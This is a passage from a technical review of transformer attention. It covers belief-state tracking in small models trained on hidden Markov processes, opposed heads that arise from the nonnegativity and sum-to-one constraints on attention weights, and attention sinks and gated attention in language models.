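Suppose that late in a text the previous token gets a weight of 0.30, the one before it 0.165, the next 0.091, and so on. Together the earlier tokens get about 0.67, which leaves 0.33 for the current token. The previous token must contribute 0.55 of a full correction with a weight of only 0.30, so the value vectors must be 1.83 times as long as a full correction. The current token's weight of 0.33 then contributes 0.61 of its correction, and its embedding must provide the other 0.39.

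With other weights, the embedding's share could be zero or negative. It is zero when self-attention continues the same geometric series, with a weight of 0.45 on the current token and about 0.25 on the previous one.

### The single-layer experiment

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate one-layer transformer for each pair of α and *x*, using about 15 million Mess3 tokens per network. Each network had a width of 64, 256 hidden neurons, and one or two heads depending on the pair. The input had no special starting token, which might have absorbed spare attention. After training, they recorded the residual stream for every possible sequence of up to ten tokens.

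In the network they describe most fully, with *x* = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the attention weights hardly depended on which tokens were in the text and decreased with distance at close to the predicted rate. This is the strictest of their tests because the predicted rate follows from *x* alone, with nothing fitted to the network.

The value vectors cluster by token at the corners of the triangle, and their lengths were inversely related to attention, as predicted. The second position gave the first an unusually large weight, and value vectors at the first position were correspondingly short. Embeddings lay near the center, parallel to the value vectors. These checks are less demanding because the predicted lengths use attention weights measured in the same network. They show that the parts fit together as the theory requires, but not every part is predicted from the theory alone.

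The embeddings at the first two positions lay along the line the theory predicted but pointed in the opposite direction, and the researchers don't know why. The first position is an extreme case of the sum-to-one rule because it can attend only to itself, so its self-attention is exactly 1.

Between the attention head and the feed-forward layer, the activations formed a fractal that closely resembled the constrained sum and differed from the true belief geometry. This is more informative than finding the true geometry at the end, because a model that predicts well must represent something equivalent to the correct belief in its last layer, but it doesn't have to represent an incorrect one halfway through. The researchers found the shape with principal component analysis, without using the theory's predictions, though they sometimes rotated the axes slightly afterward. Because this method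 picks out the directions along which activations vary most, it is unlikely to select the kind of nearly constant direction that Emneby and colleagues found. Still, the case for the mechanism rests mainly on a match between calculated and measured quantities. Shifting the intermediate activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted would test it more directly.

The feed-forward layer then brings the constrained geometry close to the true one. It has no access to earlier tokens, so it can move each point based only on its position after attention. After a long run of 0s, for example, it must lower the estimate for state A from about 0.93 to 0.82. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the overall effect as a continuous warp that stretches some regions and compresses others while keeping distinct regions apart. They have no formula for this warp, so the theory explains the attention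 layer much better than the feed-forward layer.

The formula for the intermediate geometry fits best for α between 0.2 and 0.6. Outside that range, the measured shapes gradually deviate from the predicted ones but remain similar overall. The range includes one third, where tokens carry no information. A plausible explanation is that when tokens provide stronger evidence, the simple sum approximates Bayes' rule less well, so the model can improve more during training by departing from it. Piotrowski and colleagues left these deviations to future work.

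They also note that the detailed correspondence breaks down when the first layer has many heads. The update depends only on the heads' combined output, and different individual outputs could add up to the same total. The theory may therefore still describe the sum even when it no longer describes any single head.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) provides some independent support from a different task. It examined 45 small transformers that had to infer a hidden cause from what they observed. Only one attention layer in each network was useful, and its attention weights depended only on position. For two-token inputs, the activations after that layer were almost exactly a sum of one term per token. As in Mess3, attention was fixed and tokens contributed independently, but the inputs were too short to test for decay over distance.

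### What more layers allow

Exact inference is possible in parallel if a network has enough layers. Over a whole text, Bayes' rule multiplies one matrix per token, and the matrices can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in order. With four tokens, a network could multiply the first pair and the last pair at the same time, then multiply the two results and leave the division to the end. Eight tokens take three rounds of multiplication, and 1,000 tokens take ten. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses such a tree to show how a transformer can approximate *t* successive updates with depth proportional to log *t*. The obstacle in the single-layer experiment is therefore parallel computation with very little depth.

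Trained networks with more layers get closer to the exact belief. In the published version of their paper, Piotrowski and colleagues report that later layers refine the constrained representation that the first one builds. It is less clear how far this refinement can go. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 four-layer transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps. The error in reading the belief from the final layer fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. In one network trained for 100 million steps, the error later rose again and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer cannot express the exact belief and may settle on a nearby representation that it can express. That would be a lasting effect of the architecture, but the evidence is a single run, and Farrugia-Roberts's simple model of the error curve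 doesn't match it quantitatively.

Accuracy on sequences longer than those in training provides another kind of evidence. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) trained a transformer with 2.68 million parameters on 20-token sequences from hidden Markov models. On average, the uncertainty in its predictions was within 0.000075 bits of the exact value. The error grew to 0.0125 bits at 30 tokens and 0.029 bits at 50, with no jump at the training length. The paper takes this smooth growth as strong evidence of a recursive algorithm, but that conclusion seems premature. In many hidden Markov models, including Mess3, old evidence fades, so a network that only summarized recent tokens could also get worse gradually.

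Large language models also track belief states, even for processes they first encounter in a prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov models, including versions of Mess3. Regressions recovered the belief from the residual stream with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. They then replaced the part of the activation that encodes the belief. Predictions stayed about as good when the replacement was appropriate and became much worse when it was an unrelated belief, so the models were using that part of the activation. How they compute the beliefs is still unknown. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as accurately as a rule based on only the last three to five tokens, but Balcells and colleagues stress that equal accuracy doesn't imply the same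 mechanism.

### Where the formula fails

RRXOR shows that the constrained update does not describe what transformers do in general. The formula adds up what each token reveals alone, and in RRXOR a single earlier token reveals nothing about the present state. Suppose the process has just emitted the second random bit, so that the hidden state determines the "exclusive or" that comes next. That value depends on the last two bits together, and given only one of them, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A single bit also does not indicate where in the cycle the process is, because 0 and 1 are equally common at every point. Every correction from an earlier token is therefore zero, and only the current token contributes.

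At a hackathon in 2025, a team compared this prediction with a trained transformer that had four layers, four heads per layer and no layer normalization. They recovered the belief geometry by concatenating the activations of all layers, as Shai and colleagues had done. Most heads in the last layer attended to earlier tokens, with weights that decayed with distance much as in Mess3. The value vectors also clustered loosely by token. The team couldn't determine what sets the rate of decay in RRXOR or whether it is the same across heads.

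These results are preliminary. Most of the work took two and a half days and used one briefly trained network, and the team revised its conclusions after finding errors in its first analysis. The decay may not appear in other networks. Even if it does, it needn't contradict the calculation, because by the last layer a position can already contain useful combinations of several tokens, such as the "exclusive or" of two neighbors, that are worth collecting. A formula for this case would have to start from the lower layers' output at each position instead of from single tokens. The team concluded that the constrained update needs modifying, but did not have a replacement.

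## Nonnegative attention weights and signals split across heads

Attention weights are never negative, so a head can only add value vectors. Some tasks also require subtraction, such as Mess3 with *x* above one third. There, the factor 1 − 3*x* in the constrained belief update is negative, so a token's correction changes sign at every step as it shrinks.

### When a token's influence alternates

When *x* = 0.45 and α = 0.6, the process stays in the same state in only 10 percent of steps. Observing a 0 raises the probability of state A to 0.60, but one step later the process has probably left A, and the probability falls to 0.24, below the long-run average of one third. After two steps it is 0.366, and after three it is 0.322. Each step multiplies the correction by −0.35, so it is −0.35 times its original value after one step, 0.12 times after two and −0.04 times after three.

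One head cannot write these corrections. A token's value vector is the same whichever later position reads it, and every weight that multiplies it is positive. If the vector points toward corner A of the triangle, the head raises the estimate for A at every later position, and if it points away, the head lowers the estimate at every later position. Two heads can manage it if their contributions add up to the required one:

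$$A^{(1)}_{d,s}\,f(v^{(1)}_s) + A^{(2)}_{d,s}\,f(v^{(2)}_s) = (1-3x)^{d-s}\, g_{z_s} \qquad \text{for } d > s$$

Piotrowski and colleagues give a natural solution that uses two heads. One head attends to tokens an even number of positions back, and its value vectors point toward the matching corner. The other attends to tokens an odd number of positions back, and its value vectors point the opposite way. Within each head, the attention weight is multiplied by 0.35², or about 0.12, for every two positions further back.

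For example, the two heads could use these weights late in a long text:

| Tokens back | Weight in even head | Weight in odd head | Combined influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.878 | 0 | +1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.878 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 0 | +0.12 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.107 | −0.04 |

Here the even head's value vectors are 1.14 times as long as a full correction, while the odd head's are 0.40 times as long and point the opposite way. The heads needn't divide the tokens this cleanly. Both can attend to every token, provided the even head contributes more at even distances and the odd head contributes more at odd distances, by the right amounts.

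The trained two-head networks behaved much like this. Their value vectors pointed to opposite sides of the triangle, and their average attention patterns combined into the predicted alternation. One-head networks represented the belief geometry incompletely and made worse predictions. At *x* = 0.5, where the process never stays in the same state, the one-head network's geometry was clearly wrong, while the two-head network's closely matched the exact geometry. A single layer with two heads was enough for good predictions at every setting Piotrowski and colleagues tested.

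However, the argument that one head cannot do this assumes that a linear map reads the belief straight after attention. In principle, the feed-forward layer could make one head enough. Tokens at odd-numbered and even-numbered positions could write along separate directions, and the feed-forward layer, which has access to the current position, could subtract whichever group is an odd distance away. The one-head networks had a feed-forward layer but still predicted poorly, which suggests that training didn't find this solution. So the experiment shows what training does with a second head, but it doesn't show that every one-head network must fail. Training a single head with signed weights on the same data would test more directly whether positivity is the cause, but Piotrowski and colleagues varied only the numbers of heads and layers.

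### Regression from examples in the prompt

Opposed heads also develop in a task where nothing alternates and the order of the examples doesn't matter. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained small attention networks to do linear regression from examples in the prompt. Each prompt contained 40 examples, each pairing an input $x_\ell$ of five random numbers with an answer $y_\ell$, equal to $\beta \cdot x_\ell$ plus a little noise. The network then had to predict the answer for a new input $x_q$. The coefficients $\beta$ changed from prompt to prompt, so the network couldn't memorize them. Each network had one attention layer and no feed-forward layer, layer normalization or position vectors.

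In every trained network, each head came down to two numbers. In the QK circuit, ω scaled the dot product between an example's input and the new input. In the OV circuit, μ scaled the example's answer. With *L* examples, a head's output was

$$\mu \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{e^{\,\omega\, x_\ell \cdot x_q}}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} e^{\,\omega\, x_k \cdot x_q}}\; y_\ell$$

The two numbers in each head always had the same sign. A head with positive numbers attends most to examples whose inputs point in the same direction as the new one, and adds their answers. A head with negative numbers attends most to examples whose inputs point the opposite way, and subtracts their answers. Both kinds of head are useful because flipping the sign of a linear function's input flips the sign of its answer.

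In the two-head network, ω was about 0.13 in one head and −0.13 in the other, and μ was about 3.5 and −3.5. One four-head network had a positive head, two negative heads that shared the opposite role, and a fourth head with ω and μ both close to zero. In both networks, the values of μ added up to roughly zero.

To see what such a pair computes, write $s_\ell$ for the dot product $x_\ell \cdot x_q$, $\bar{s}$ for its average over the examples, and γ for the size of ω. When $\gamma s_\ell$ is small, $e^{\gamma s_\ell}$ is close to $1 + \gamma s_\ell$. The positive head's attention weight on example ℓ is then

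$$\frac{1 + \gamma s_\ell}{L(1 + \gamma \bar{s})} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{L} + \frac{\gamma (s_\ell - \bar{s})}{L}$$

and the negative head's is

$$\frac{1}{L} - \frac{\gamma (s_\ell - \bar{s})}{L}.$$

The approximation is reasonable for the trained network. A typical dot product has a size of about 2.2, which gives a score of about 0.28. The approximation gives 1.28 for $e^{0.28}$, and the actual value is 1.32.

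When the negative head's contribution cancels the positive head's, the two 1/*L* terms disappear. Writing μ for the size of the output weights and $\bar{x}$ for the average input, the prediction becomes

$$\hat{y}_q \approx \frac{2\mu\gamma}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} y_\ell\, (x_\ell - \bar{x}) \cdot x_q$$

This is also the result of one step of gradient descent. Suppose we start with all coefficients at zero and want to reduce the squared error on the examples, after subtracting the average input from each one:

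$$\frac{1}{2L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(\beta \cdot (x_\ell - \bar{x}) - y_\ell\big)^2$$

At β = 0, the direction of steepest decrease is $\frac{1}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell (x_\ell - \bar{x})$. Taking a step of size η in that direction and multiplying the resulting β by $x_q$ gives the formula above with η = 2μγ. The learned values correspond to a step size of 0.887, and the theory He and colleagues derived gives an optimum of 0.879 for this amount of data and noise. The network computes the result of the step in a single pass, without changing its weights.

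Four examples with scores of 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2 show the cancellation.

| Score | Positive head's weight | Negative head's weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

A network with one softmax head learned a different method, with ω at 0.52 and μ at 1.42. This method averages the answers, giving more weight to those with similar inputs, and scales up the result. Its predictions were worse. He et al. derive an approximate formula for the expected squared error. With the learned values, it gives about 0.38 for one head and 0.22 for two, both including 0.10 of noise that no method could predict. Using more than two heads made almost no difference.

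Linear attention, which omits softmax and uses the dot product divided by *L* as the weight, needs only one head for the gradient step because its weights can be negative and have no constant 1/*L* term to cancel. This is good evidence that softmax is the reason for the second head, since the task is the same and only the attention changes. When He and colleagues varied the prompt length, the linear version's error rose with longer prompts because its learned weights depended on there being 40 examples, while the error of the softmax networks kept falling.

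The data affected other parts of the mechanism. When the five input numbers were correlated, the QK circuit learned a matrix close to the inverse of their covariance matrix, which corrects for the correlations, instead of applying a simple dot product. The two heads still had opposite signs.

### What the second head cancels

Networks can learn opposed heads even when attention weights are allowed to be negative, which complicates the explanation that they do so because weights cannot be negative. In another experiment, He and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with other functions, still dividing by the total so that the weights summed to one. One of these functions was 1 + *Cz*, where *z* is the score and *C* is a constant. It is negative for scores below −1/*C*, so it allows negative attention weights. The two heads still took on opposite signs for all three values of *C* tested,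 with a step size of 0.88 each time.

The trained networks made little use of negative weights. With *C* = 1, the learned ω was about 0.2, so a weight became negative only if the dot product was below about −5, a magnitude more than twice the typical one. A much larger ω would produce more negative weights, but it would also make the total that the function divides by vary more. For some prompts, that total would be close to zero and the output would be enormous. He and colleagues used only two-head networks in this experiment, so it doesn't show how well a single head that allows negative weights could do.

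What the second head cancels is the 1/*L* term, a baseline that every head with normalized weights carries. If *L* weights sum to one, their average is 1/*L*. Each head therefore adds μ times the plain average of all the answers, whatever the new input is. That average contains no useful information about the new answer, but it varies from prompt to prompt and so adds error. In the approximate formula, its contribution is

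$$\frac{1+\sigma^2}{L}\Big(\sum_h \mu_h\Big)^2$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.1 in the experiment, and the sum runs over heads. For a single head with μ = 3.5, this would be 0.34, more than three times the unavoidable noise. A lone head can limit the damage by using a smaller μ, as the trained one did, but two opposed heads can remove it completely. Gradient descent on this term shifts every μ by the same amount until they sum to zero, which explains why the zero-sum pattern appeared early in training.

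Normalization and positivity each produce a baseline on their own. Weights that sum to one have a positive average, and so do nonnegative weights unless they are all zero. Removing the baseline therefore requires removing both constraints, as linear attention does. The experiment with 1 + *Cz* shows that opposed heads can develop without positivity, but it doesn't show that positivity would be harmless in a head without normalization.

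In Mess3, one head isn't enough because attention weights can't be negative. The required influences of +1, −0.35, +0.12, −0.04 and so on sum to about 0.74. If negative weights were allowed, one head could produce these influences by giving the tokens weights of 1.35, −0.47, +0.17, −0.06 and so on, which sum to one, and shortening its value vectors to 0.74 of a full correction. The opposed heads in the two experiments look alike but arise from different constraints, so we can't tell from such a pair alone which constraint caused it.

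A single head can also remove the baseline. *ZeroS* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) expands softmax in the same way and subtracts its constant term, so that the weights sum to zero and some become negative. In the four-example table, subtracting 0.25 from the positive head's weights leaves about +0.05, 0, 0 and −0.05. That is half of what the pair produces, and doubling μ would make up the difference. Networks using *ZeroS* matched or outperformed standard softmax attention on a range of benchmarks. The design also changes how the head calculates its scores and adds learned gates, so these results don't isolate the effect of removing the baseline.

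*FAAST* (2026) reports a larger effect in image classification with linear attention. Accuracy was close to chance with nonnegative weights, and subtracting the average weight raised it to between 32 and 40 percent, depending on the number of training images. *FAAST* attributes the improvement to negative weights, but subtracting the average also removes the baseline, so either change could be responsible.

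### Attention that allows negative weights

*Differential Transformer* (2024) builds a pair of opposed attention patterns into each head:

$$\left[\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) - \lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\right]V$$

The head computes two sets of attention weights, subtracts a learned multiple λ of the second set from the first, and applies the result to one set of value vectors. The aim was to cancel "attention noise", the weight that both sets put on irrelevant tokens. The final weights sum to 1 − λ, so the subtraction also shrinks the baseline.

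A standard transformer could build the same operation from two heads with opposite output matrices. In *Differential Transformer V2*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this but assume it is hard to learn, because two separate sets of weights must become exact negatives of each other. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) made the related conjecture that confining a head's output to the convex hull makes the network harder to train. They found that networks without this constraint were less sensitive to training settings.

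The small networks in the Mess3 and regression experiments learned opposed heads, so training can produce them. But Skianis and colleagues found a simple task where it didn't. The network had to output *u* after the first token and 1.5*u* − 0.5*v* after the second, where *u* and *v* are vectors belonging to the first and second token. With one softmax head, the squared error was 0.275, the lowest this architecture can reach. Two heads can solve the task exactly if one attends to the first token and writes 1.5*u*, while the other attends to the second and writes −0.5*v*. Yet with two heads, the average error over three training runs was still 0.275. It fell to 0.092 with four heads, 0.028 with eight and 0.002 with sixteen. A single differential head solved the task almost perfectly.

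In language models, the benefit of differential attention is less clear. *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in the original experiments, without an extra normalization step on each head, differential attention performed almost the same as standard attention. Ye and colleagues have since removed that step and still report a reduction in loss of 0.02 to 0.03 after one trillion training tokens. Their design also had a lower loss than a standard transformer given extra heads to match the number of parameters. These results came from training runs that were still in progress.

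Skianis and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether the negative weights themselves matter. In their Backpack, where no later step can reverse a sign, differential weights improved predictions. The researchers then tested variants that each kept only some of the changes:

| Rule for combining word vectors | Negative weights | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of weights, added | No | 28% |
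| One set, total free to differ from one | No | 9% |
| Cog Attention | Yes | −11% |
| Two sets of weights, subtracted | Yes | 100% |

*Integral Transformer* (2025) describes Cog Attention, which applies softmax to the absolute values of the scores and then restores their signs. This method gave no improvement, even though 39 percent of its total weight was negative. Allowing negative weights is therefore not enough, although about three quarters of the improvement from differential weights seems to require them. Each variant had only one training run. Relaxing the sum-to-one rule made little difference here, unlike in the regression task.

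The trained Backpack sometimes used its negative weights in intuitive ways. In a financial context, for example, the weight on the "river" meaning of "bank" went from −0.10 to −0.50. When Skianis and colleagues removed the negative weights from the trained network, perplexity rose from 23.5 to 350. The damage was no greater after words with many meanings, so suppressing wrong meanings isn't the main function of these weights. The network had come to depend on subtraction, although a network trained without negative weights reached a perplexity of 24.60, only about one point higher than the original.

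In other architectures, later parts of the network can more easily compensate for a lack of negative weights. Adding differential attention to the layers below the differential Backpack's final step worsened predictions, raising perplexity to 24.78. *XCTFormer* (2026), a time-series model with signed attention, performed about 1.3 percent worse when its designers set all negative weights to zero.

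Even where performance barely changes, the heads may learn different things. Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained a differential transformer and compared its heads with a standard transformer's. The differential heads gave negative weights to a substantial fraction of tokens. In most layers they also spread their attention more widely than standard heads, which contradicts the idea that subtraction works by reducing irrelevant weights to zero. The two sets of weights inside a differential head were similar for most tokens but differed more for the tokens that received the most attention, so subtracting one set from the other mainly canceled what the two sets shared.

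The heads also duplicated one another less, and their importance was more evenly distributed. Giving a standard transformer fewer, wider heads didn't have this effect. In one example, where the model had to work out which of two people a sentence referred to, differential heads gave the irrelevant name a negative weight, while standard heads gave it a high positive weight and left the OV circuit to filter it out. These comparisons support the view that signed weights let the QK circuit do some of what the OV circuit would otherwise do. They don't establish that the signs caused every difference, because the learned λ also made training more stable.

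Kong and colleagues noticed that, apart from their signs, differential weights often resembled ordinary softmax weights. They therefore kept softmax attention in existing models and added a step that subtracts a transformed copy of a head's output from that output. They trained this step together with the models' key, value and output matrices. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the average benchmark score rose from 60.2 to 64.2, while the best other training method they tried on the same data reached 61.9. The added step changes what a head writes without making any attention weight negative, so the improvement isn't evidence for signed attention. The step works more like the standard networks in this section, where the QK circuit produced positive weights and the OV circuit supplied the sign.

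## Attention weights that sum to one, and attention sinks

Many heads are useful only in particular contexts, such as computer code. In other contexts, their attention weights still have to sum to one, and most of the weight usually goes to an attention sink, typically the first token.

### How a sink switches a head off

Suppose the single head from the earlier example, with value vectors (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2), has nothing useful to add. If it scores all three tokens equally, it writes their average, (1.67, 1.67), into the residual stream. If another token comes before them, with a value vector close to zero and a much higher score, the head's output is much closer to zero.

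| Token | Score | Exponential | Attention weight | Value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 403.4 | 0.993 | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.050, 0.050) |
| Second | 0 | 1.0 | 0.002 | (3, 0) | (0.007, 0) |
| Third | 0 | 1.0 | 0.002 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.007) |
| Fourth | 0 | 1.0 | 0.002 | (2, 2) | (0.005, 0.005) |

The head now writes about (0.06, 0.06), which is 27 times smaller. It can still write a large output, but only when some token's score exceeds the sink's. For example, if a different query gives the second token a score of 10, that token gets 98 percent of the attention and the output is about (2.95, 0).

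For this to work, the first token needs a high score from almost every query. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that its key vector is unusually short, but queries point in nearly the same direction, so the dot product is still large. Any token in first place can be the sink, not just the special start marker that many models put before a text, and the first token is the only one that every position can attend to under a causal mask.

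A head could also write nothing by spreading its attention over value vectors that cancel out. Once most of the attention is on one token, however, the others have too little weight to cancel it. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that if a token gets a share of at least 1 − ε and the head's output is no longer than δ, the token's value vector has length at most

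$$\frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

where *V* is the length of the longest value vector. They also trained a single head to output zero for some tokens and to reproduce the rest. Training could have found a cancellation, but in the runs they tested it found a sink with a value vector near zero.

### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo designed a task that one kind of softmax network cannot solve without a sink. Each text starts with a fixed marker. One later token, at a random position, is a trigger, and the rest are ordinary tokens with random content. The network must output zero at every position except the trigger, where it must output the average of all tokens so far except the marker. If the text is the marker, *a*, *b*, the trigger *t*, and *c*, the correct outputs are 0, 0, 0, (*a* + *b* + *t*)/3 and 0.

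The first theorem covers a network that consists only of one attention layer with one head. If the network's largest error on any text is small enough, then on all but a tiny fraction of texts, the head must give the marker at least 99 percent of its attention at every position except the trigger. The same holds for any other share below 100 percent.

The proof assumes the opposite, that a nearly perfect head often leaves a noticeable share of its attention on ordinary tokens, and derives a contradiction:

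1. At the first position, the head can attend only to the marker, and it must output zero. The marker's value vector is therefore almost zero.
2. At some position before the trigger, an ordinary token *z* often gets a sizable weight. The head must also output zero in a very short text with little besides the marker and *z*, where nothing can cancel *z*'s contribution. Adding tokens only lowers *z*'s weight, so its contribution to the longer text is almost zero too. Since its weight there is sizable, its value vector must be almost zero.
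3. Because this happens often and the content is random, there must be two such tokens, *z* and *z′*, with clearly different content and value vectors that are both almost zero.
4. Now place each of them between the marker and a trigger *t*. The correct outputs are (*z* + *t*)/2 and (*z′* + *t*)/2. But only the trigger's value vector contributes anything, so both of the head's outputs lie on a single line. Ran-Milo shows that *z* and *z′* can differ in a direction that leads off this line, so the head must get at least one of the two texts wrong.

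A separate argument extends the result to positions after the trigger. The head has to use the content of ordinary tokens later, so it can't reduce their contribution by shrinking their value vectors. It has to lower their attention weights instead, and because the weights sum to one, the weight removed must move to other tokens.

The proof still works if the weights don't sum to exactly one, as long as their total never falls below some positive constant and adding a token never raises another token's weight.

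ReLU attention breaks the first of these conditions. It replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't divide by the total. In Ran-Milo's construction, the query at the trigger gives every token except the marker a score of 1, while queries at all other positions give every token a score of 0. The head divides the scores by the number of tokens so far, not counting the marker, because ReLU attention would otherwise add the tokens up instead of averaging them. With the trigger at position 4, the weights are 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. At other positions all the weights are zero, so the output is exactly zero. The marker never gets any attention. ReLU weights are still nonnegative, so this comparison separates the sum-to-one rule from positivity better than the experiments with opposed heads did.

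Ran-Milo then trained networks on texts of 16 tokens. Across 1,000 test texts, the one-layer softmax network gave the marker nearly all of its attention at every ordinary position, with almost no variation. The ReLU network solved the task about as accurately but gave the marker almost no attention.

### How much weaker the multi-layer theorem is

For a network with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer must have a sink at one or more ordinary positions. The theorem doesn't show which layer, and the other layers and positions may have no sink.

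It also covers an unusual kind of network, a stack of single attention heads without a residual stream, feed-forward layers or position vectors. The first proof carries over because the output of such a stack is still a weighted average of transformed input tokens. The second token's weight in that average is the product of its attention weights on itself in each layer. If that attention weight is at least 0.1 in each of four layers, the final weight is at least 0.0001. This is positive, as the proof requires, but so small that the theorem applies only to networks with an extremely small error.

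Real transformers can also solve the task with two heads in one layer, without a sink at any ordinary position. At those positions, both heads spread their attention evenly and write opposite vectors, which add up to zero. At the trigger, the first head averages the tokens after the marker, while the second attends to the marker, whose value vector is zero, so the sum of the two outputs is the correct average.

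Training doesn't seem to favor this solution. When Ran-Milo trained networks with residual connections, every head in a two-layer model with two heads per layer developed a strong sink. In a four-layer model with four heads per layer, only some heads did. ReLU versions of both models had no sinks. So softmax still causes the sinks in models with several heads, but the proof no longer shows that they are unavoidable.

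### Dormant heads in released models

Ran-Milo modeled the task on heads that other researchers had found in language models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes one in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the start marker. Of the tokens in the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest, so the head writes a lot when the previous token is an apostrophe and very little otherwise.

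Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B whose attention pattern depends on the kind of text. On code from GitHub it attends to many different tokens, and on Wikipedia articles it attends to the first token. When they set its output to zero, predictions became much worse on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia. This result is stronger evidence than the attention pattern alone, because it shows that the head contributes almost nothing when it attends to the sink. They chose this head because its behavior is easy to describe. Many others also switch on and off, but under conditions that are harder to interpret.

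Sinks are very common in large models. Barbero and colleagues found that 46 percent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B gave the first token at least 80 percent of their attention on average, as did 73 percent in the 70B model and 78 percent in the 405B model. These averages come from 170 prompts, so some of these heads may become active on other text.

Some sinks do more than absorb attention. Fesser and colleagues found two kinds in DINOv2, an image model. In early and middle layers, the sinks' value vectors were less than a fifth of the usual length, as in a dormant head. Many sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length, so the head added nearly the same vector to every position. Fesser and colleagues call these broadcast sinks. The two kinds look alike in a plot of attention weights, so telling them apart requires checking the value vectors.

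### Giving heads another way to switch off

If heads use sinks because they can't output zero directly, a head that can do so shouldn't need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by adding a gate to each head:

$$o'_d = \sigma(W_g x_d) \odot o_d$$

Here $o_d$ is the head's weighted average before the output matrix, $x_d$ is the normalized residual stream at the position that is attending, and $W_g$ is a learned matrix. The sigmoid σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, which multiplies the matching coordinate of $o_d$. When these values are close to zero, the head writes almost nothing, wherever it attends.

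The main experiments used a model with 15 billion parameters, 2.54 billion of them active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens. The gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. Perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.761, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8. Adding extra heads with the same number of parameters as the gate lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

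Qiu and colleagues also weakened the gate in several ways:

| Type of gate | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate value for each coordinate | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One value per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Same values for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Applied to value vectors instead | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Same values for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Values between 0.5 and 1 only | 45.1% | 5.900 |

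The gate in the last row adds parameters and responds to the input, but it can't shrink a head's output by more than half, and the sink is almost as strong as without a gate. So when gating removes the sink, it does so because heads can switch off, not because gating changes the network in some other way. Removing the sink accounts for only part of the gain in performance, since this gate still achieved nearly half of the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute this gate's improvement to the nonlinear step it adds between the value and output matrices.

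Gating made a larger difference on long texts. After Qiu and colleagues extended the models' context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a long-context benchmark, and the ungated model 31.7. Before the extension, the two were almost equal at 32,000 tokens (79.8 and 79.5). A sink therefore seems to do little harm at the lengths a model was trained on. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the sink adapts badly when the method for extending the context changes the attention scores, but they haven't established this.

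Another approach is to give every head an imaginary token to attend to, with a learned score and a value vector of zero. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained models of 10 million to 350 million parameters this way. In the largest model, the first token's share of attention fell from 11 to 0.7 percent, and its value vector returned to normal length. The imaginary token took 53 percent of the attention, so heads stayed inactive at least as much as before but no longer needed a real token to do so.

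Predictions improved only slightly. The loss fell by 0.0185 at 10 million parameters and 0.0052 at 124 million. At 350 million, it fell by an average of 0.0103, but the reductions across the three training runs ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0271. Wang argues that larger models already get close to true inactivity with an ordinary sink, so a built-in alternative adds little.

Both designs are now used in much larger models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, according to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), and OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a learned score like Wang's. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) compared released models and found weaker sinks in Qwen3-Next and none on real tokens in gpt-oss. These models differ from others in many ways, so the controlled experiments are still better evidence of cause. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention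 Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that Qiu and colleagues' results only go up to 15 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens, less than developers now deploy.

Gating may not remove every kind of sink. In Fesser and colleagues' image models, it eliminated the sinks of dormant heads but increased the number of broadcast sinks. This makes sense if broadcast sinks have a different function, sending the same information to every position, because a gate doesn't give a head a new way to do that.

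### Necessity, training and over-mixing

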